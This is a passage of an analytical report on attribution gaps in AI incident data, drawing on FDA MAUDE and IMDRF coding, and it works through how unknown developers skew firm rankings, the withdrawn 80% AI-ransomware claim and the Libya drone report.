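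MAUDE also handles corrections differently from what IMDRF recommends. The FDA adds device problems from follow-up reports to the ones already listed, so in the ventilator example a reader might see both "Insufficient Device Problem Information" and "Failure to Power Up", although the second was supposed to replace the first.

### Device identifiers and missing details

MAUDE has fields for the brand name, model number, manufacturer, lot number and unique device identifier. The unique device identifier combines a fixed device identifier, which specifies the company and the version or model, with a product identifier, which can specify a single item or batch, for example by its serial or lot number. MAUDE shows the device identifier in full but removes details such as serial numbers from the product identifier.

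MAUDE doesn't display fields that the reporter left empty, so a missing brand name looks the same as a field that didn't apply. IMDRF's "insufficient information" codes are supposed to prevent this confusion.

Missing details also limit the investigation. In one of IMDRF's examples, air passed through a dialysis line without setting off an alarm. The serial number was unreadable, so the manufacturer couldn't search the device's history. In the case of the fractured catheter, the manufacturer knew the type of product but not the lot number, so it couldn't do the same kind of check. Similarly, a coder may know that a lawyer used ChatGPT but not which model wrote the answer.

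Complaints sometimes go to the wrong company. A manufacturer that learns of an event involving another firm's device must forward the information to the FDA, which adds a note to the published narrative explaining how the agency received the report. A developer wrongly named in an AI incident record would benefit from an equally standard procedure.

### Reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well this system works for AI. It linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) process to 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports for devices without AI.

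Most of the reports concerned a few products. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues put the share from fewer than five devices at over 98%. That seems too high, because the four most common product codes in their own breakdown account for only 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated, but Babic and colleagues rightly decline to call the two most-reported products unsafe, since their makers may report more diligently.

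Reports on AI devices also lacked more basic information than device reports in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% doesn't match the underlying counts, in which 610 of 943 reports, or 65%, lack the information. The gap between the two groups is large either way, but AI may not be the reason. The glucose monitor is sold directly to consumers, and a patient reporting a problem from home may give fewer details than a hospital would. Comparing the monitor with ordinary home glucose meters would show whether the AI made any difference.

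The study also cannot show how often reports fail to identify the product. The researchers had to match each report to a known AI device, so they would probably have missed a report with the product's name missing or badly misspelt. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has the same limitation, because it retrieved MAUDE reports up to August 2024 by manufacturer and device name.

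Manufacturers classified only two of the 943 events as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, and both classifications look wrong. In November 2018 a woman reported that her husband, who used the monitor, had died, but according to a later clarification in the report, his death was unrelated to it. In February 2019 a man reported his wife's death but said she had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. The FDA tells reporters to classify an event as a death only if they believe the device was or may have been a factor. IMDRF has a separate code, "Death Not Related to Reported Adverse Event", for recording a death without attributing it to the device.

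*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported events, including one death, among 691 AI devices. Only 36 of the devices (5.2%) had reported events. The lack of reports for the other 655 does not show that they were safe, for the reasons the FDA gives about underreporting.

Correctly classifying an event as a death wouldn't establish what the AI did. Babic and colleagues distinguish a death during a device's use from a death due to the device, and both from a death due to its AI. The microbe reports also seldom make clear whether the AI was responsible or how serious the errors were. Many of the misidentifications apparently came from gaps in the system's library of known microbes. A count of software faults would also miss harm from user errors and from the way people applied AI devices. Babic and colleagues cite work by Correia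 and others on reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that both were especially likely to cause harm.

### Hardware codes and software failures

Babic and colleagues argue that the usual idea of a "malfunction" doesn't describe the ways AI tends to fail. A model that works well for the population it was trained on may work badly for another. It may also become less accurate as its patients change, even with the same software.

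IMDRF now has codes for at least some AI-related causes. In its last example, software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia misses a case in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The manufacturer finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. It codes the finding as "Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified" and the conclusion as "Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process".

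These labels are useful, but they are in annexes C and D, which have no field in MAUDE's public list. Someone reading only the displayed codes would see "False Negative Result", which IMDRF also uses for a laboratory test that missed a virus or other pathogen. The device problem annex has a software category, A11, but this result belongs to A09, so a researcher who counted only A11 to find AI failures would miss IMDRF's own example of one.

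The codes are also less precise for software than for hardware. The component code in the battery example distinguishes a capacitor from a battery, but the one in the X-ray example would be "Computer Software" whether the error began in the model, the data or the hospital's connection to the software. The problem was noticed only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. If earlier versions had handled such patients well, the update may have been as much a cause as the training data. None of the codes in the X-ray example records the version or the update.

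IMDRF (2026) received 380 requests to change its terminology in the latest cycle and accepted 128. The new release adds 40 codes, including 28 for patients' signs and symptoms but none for device problems or conclusions. It also changes the entries for "Cause Not Established" and "Device Not Returned", so researchers who count either over time need to check which release applied.

### Borrowing the annexes for AI incidents

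An AI incident database doesn't need hundreds of codes to copy the basic structure. For the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, an editor could fill in four short fields:

- **Observed problem:** false citations in a court filing.
- **Type of investigation:** the firm's letter and news reports, with no logs examined.
- **Findings:** AI invented some of the citations, but the letter doesn't mark which.
- **Conclusion:** tool and developer not established.

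In the cloned-voice case, the type of investigation might be "the worker's account only, no recording examined". That would show readers how little evidence supports the record. The editor could add the entry from the source they already have open.

The "pending" codes work for medical devices because the manufacturer must file another report. They are harder to use in a volunteer database of AI incidents, which no one is required to update. Its editors could give each pending entry a review date and change it to "not established" if no new information has appeared by then.

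## How vague attributions distort policy debates

A missing developer name does little harm in a single record, because the reader can see that it's missing. When researchers turn records into percentages, readers can no longer see these gaps. A legislator who hears that one firm accounts for a fifth of AI incidents can't tell whether that means a fifth of all incidents or a fifth of those with a named developer.

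### How far a firm's share can move

Suppose a database holds 1,000 incidents. No source identifies the developer in 450 of them, and sources name firm X as the developer in 110 of the other 550. X's share of the attributed incidents is 110/550, or 20%.

If each incident has one developer and the recorded names are right, X's true share is between 11% and 56%. It is 110/1,000, or 11%, if X made none of the 450 unidentified systems, and (110 + 450)/1,000, or 56%, if it made all of them.

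The 20% figure is correct only if X's share of the unidentified systems equals its share of the identified ones, which is unlikely if X is famous. An analyst could assume that X's share of the unidentified systems is no higher, which narrows the range to between 11% and 20%. But this assumption can also be wrong, because lawyers who misuse a well-known chatbot have good reason not to name it. The analyst should therefore state the assumption next to the result.

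Rankings are just as unreliable. If 55 incidents name firm Y, Y seems to be involved in half as many incidents as X. But Y would be involved in more than X if it had made just 56 more of the 450 unidentified systems than X had.

Trends can mislead even when a firm's true share stays the same. Suppose X makes 20% of the systems involved in incidents every year, and reporters name it as readily as its rivals. There are 1,000 incidents each year, and reporters identify the developer in 550 of them the first year and 700 the second. The number of incidents naming X rises 27%, from 110 to 140, only because reporting improved.

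### Unknown developers in MIT's tracker

The real proportion of incidents with an unknown developer has been close to the one in this example. In an earlier version of its AI Incident Tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository reported that the developer was unknown in almost half of incidents. OpenAI had the most incidents of any known developer, with 14%, followed by Meta, with 10%.

Those two percentages cover only incidents whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported. "Unknown" was probably one of the ten, because otherwise the other eight developers would have to average 9.5% each without any of them passing Meta's 10%. If "unknown" made up 48% of the group, OpenAI's share of the incidents with a named developer was 27%, and its true share of the group could be from 14% to 62%, depending on how many of the "unknown" incidents involved OpenAI. Someone could cite 14% to make OpenAI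 look better or 27% to make it look worse without misquoting the data.

The repository also reported that OpenAI's share of incidents with a substantial effect on national security had risen every year since 2021. Its systems may well have played a growing part in such incidents, but reporters may also have become more likely to identify ChatGPT. Readers would need each year's share of incidents with an unknown developer to judge how much that mattered.

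The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes the current tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents, but gives no updated share for unknown developers. A new figure would be hard to compare with the old one because the AIID has been replacing its "Unknown" tags with role classes. Software that treated a role class such as "Voice cloning technology developers" as a developer's name would count fewer unknowns even if no more developers had been identified.

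Some of the companies involved in an incident are also easier to identify than others. The victim of a deepfake advertisement on Facebook knows where it appeared but seldom knows which software made the video, so the record lists Meta but not the software's maker. Lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate the platform first, since it can take the advertisement down, but the video tool's absence from the record is not a good reason to do so.

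### Incidents that drop out of the analysis

The study by Allmendinger and colleagues shows how much the mix of incidents can change when researchers need a company's name. Misuse by malicious actors made up 43% of their 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 they could match to company filings, while the share of AI system safety failures rose from 13% to 30%.

Allmendinger and colleagues explain the fall in misuse's share of incidents by the lack of a named actor in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, but missing names can account for only part of it, a fall from 43% to 29% at most. If those 1,706 incidents are removed from the full dataset, misuse still makes up 2,122 of the remaining 7,295, or 29%. Removing other kinds of incident that lack names would only raise that share.

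The main cause is probably that a match also required a company with SEC filings from before and after the incident. Only about 7% of the misuse incidents with a named actor met these conditions, compared with about a third of all other incidents.

Leaving out the unmatched incidents was reasonable because the study is about what companies tell investors, but the matched incidents should not be treated as representative of AI harm in general. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, which is about 16% of all 9,001. Even if these five companies accounted for every incident excluded for lack of suitable filings, their share of all incidents would be only 20%. A lawmaker who saw only the 76% figure might conclude that rules for five companies would address most AI harm.

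The study's main finding is less vulnerable to this bias. Companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk in 62% of system failures but only 1% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, a gap of 61 percentage points. To check whether a few large firms produced the gap, Allmendinger and colleagues looked at the 13 companies involved in both kinds of incident and still found a gap of 52 points. This comparison doesn't recover the missing incidents, but it prevents differences between companies from driving the result.

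### Incident counts and safety rates

Knowing every developer's name still wouldn't show which products are safest. Suppose firm X has 500 million users and is named in 110 incidents, while firm Y has 100 million users and is named in 55. X has 0.22 incidents per million users and Y has 0.55, so Y's rate is two and a half times as high even though its count is half as large.

The 450 unidentified incidents make even these rates uncertain. X's rate could be as high as 1.12 per million and Y's as high as 5.05, so the ranges overlap and the data don't show which product is safer. The number of users is also a crude measure of use, because one person may ask a chatbot a question a month while another relies on it all day.

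Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count on an AIID entity page may reflect a company's wide range of products, past overtagging or a later clean-up. They advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data, because merging two entities can also change a total without any new incident.

People also misread totals for the whole industry. Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a blog post for technology companies, reported that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. It cited a survey in which more organisations reported several incidents a year, and concluded that "models are breaking more often".

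The 55% rise in documented incidents doesn't support that conclusion. If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025, incidents per use fell. Many incidents also involve no breakdown. The MIT AI Risk Repository attributed 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, whose tools often work as intended.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, two researchers at MIT Sloan and two people from the cybersecurity company Safe Security wrote a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It reported that "AI-enabled" criminal groups had carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%.

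Siegel and colleagues reached the figure by labelling eight groups "AI-enabled" and counting all their attacks, whether or not AI played a part in them, including 815 by LockBit. Even if all eight labels were right, the number of attacks that used AI could be anywhere from eight, one for each group, to all 2,272.

The total of 2,811 also appears to cover only ten groups that Siegel and colleagues had selected, not all ransomware attacks. A later table in the paper lists ten "AI associated" groups with their attacks in each year, and the 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the share of eight of these ten groups. The other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. Since the table calls them "AI associated" too, the same method could have produced a figure of 100%.

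Some of the evidence for the labels was weak. Siegel and colleagues counted 314 attacks from 2024 by a group called Akira, but for these they cited a web page whose title included a warning that Akira was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

They also used "AI" for what may have been ordinary automation. They described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of self-spreading malware from 2017, as "AI-powered", and said the older malware Emotet had "AI-like features". A program can copy itself, search a network and switch off antivirus software by following fixed instructions. If nobody knows how the attackers' software worked, calling it AI conceals that from readers.

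The claim became stronger as people repeated it, starting in the paper itself. In the main text, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the attackers, but in the summary they made a claim about the attacks themselves, writing that AI "drives" 80% of them. By September 2025, Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". According to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence".

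Security researchers then objected. Kevin Beaumont wrote that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as adding that incident response firms still trace attacks mostly to familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper after widespread criticism. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that the school also gave the blog post a more neutral title.

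The withdrawal doesn't show that ransomware groups avoid AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies very few recent incidents involving malicious actors as cyberattacks, but that is weak evidence too. A company whose files are locked rarely learns what tools the attackers used, so an AI-assisted attack could easily be missing from an AI incident database.

### The Libya drone report

In the ransomware case, people inferred from the attackers' identity that AI had played a role. In 2021, headlines about an autonomous drone attack in Libya relied on a report that named a weapon but left its part in the fighting unclear.

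The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that when forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated in 2020, their opponents "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops and supply convoys. According to the panel, the opponents used unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can circle before it strikes. The "or" leaves open which weapon hit any given target.

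The panel was firmer in the next paragraph, where it wrote that both kinds of weapon had continually harassed the retreating units, so it evidently believed that autonomous weapons took part. It also wrote that their operators had programmed them to attack without needing a data connection. But the passage doesn't identify any strike by a Kargu-2 or anyone it killed or injured, and it doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 selected a human target by itself.

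Readers can't easily check the claim, because a single footnote covers the panel's whole account of how the fighting changed. The footnote lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media commentary, but doesn't show which of them supports the sentence about the Kargu-2. The panel was more careful about an attack in Qasr Bin Ghashir that killed 17 civilians, saying its images were too coarse to identify the type or origin of the explosives.

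A coder could enter the attacks on the retreating forces as the event, list the Kargu-2 as a possible system, and mark "autonomous selection of a human target" as "not established". In arms control debates, someone who wants limits on autonomous weapons can cite the panel as evidence that such weapons had reached a battlefield, but the passage is much weaker evidence that one had killed a person without a human choosing the target.

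### Known and possible effects on policy

The ransomware episode shows that a poorly supported number can spread under a university's name for months, but not that this one affected policy. Siegel and colleagues urged executives to act on their findings, and a company that believed them might have bought AI defences before fixing its passwords and updates. That would have been a costly mistake, but none of the coverage of the withdrawal documents a company or government making it.

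Headlines about the Libya report may have made some people more willing to support a ban on autonomous weapons, but the report can't show whether they did. Many people had already objected to such weapons on other grounds.

Incident databases reach public debate. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used results from its tracker, which it designed partly for policymakers. Allmendinger and colleagues use their results to argue that public authorities should make companies pay for harms to society, for instance through fines. These are examples of incident data in policy arguments. It is much harder to find a documented case from 2026 in which a legislature or regulator relied on incident counts to make a decision.

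Vague attributions could still plausibly distort decisions. A legislator with little time could easily use a ranking of companies to decide whom to investigate, and would then start with the firms that reporters find easiest to name. Researchers could test this by looking for incident counts in committee reports and regulators' impact assessments, then checking whether the officials mentioned the unknown developers.

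### When a vague record is enough

Too much caution about attribution can also do harm, because records that name no developer can still reveal a real problem, such as people using AI to deceive others. The MIT AI Risk Repository placed 329 of 426 incidents involving malicious actors (77%) in one category: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. It also reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

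The method used for firm X shows why. On the MIT page that covers 988 incidents, coders marked 416 as intentional and 12 as "Other". The share of intentional incidents is 42.1% if none of those 12 was intentional and 43.3% if all were. That range is just over one percentage point wide, compared with 45 points for firm X. The narrower range doesn't allow for coding errors or for incidents that never reached the press, but missing developer names don't widen it.

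How much a policymaker needs to know depends on the proposal. The cloned manager's voice would be relevant to at least three:

| Proposal | What the evidence must show | Is "Voice cloning technology developers" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must call back before making urgent payments | Fraudsters imitate managers' voices | Yes |
| Voice-cloning services must check that the speaker consents | Fraudsters use commercial services, not only free models on their own computers | No |
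| A regulator orders one company to change its product | Fraudsters use that product, and a change would make fraud harder | No |

In the first row, waiting for names would be a mistake. Suppose such calls defraud 40 companies a month and a call-back rule would prevent half of those losses. If a regulator spent six months trying to identify the tools before adopting the rule, 120 more companies would lose money, and the rule would be the same whichever tools were involved. In the third row, a regulator that acted without a name could punish the wrong company and leave the tool the fraudsters used untouched.

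Even for the call-back rule, a pattern in news reports needs outside confirmation. Banks' fraud records would be a good check, since a bank learns of a disputed payment whether or not a newspaper covers it.
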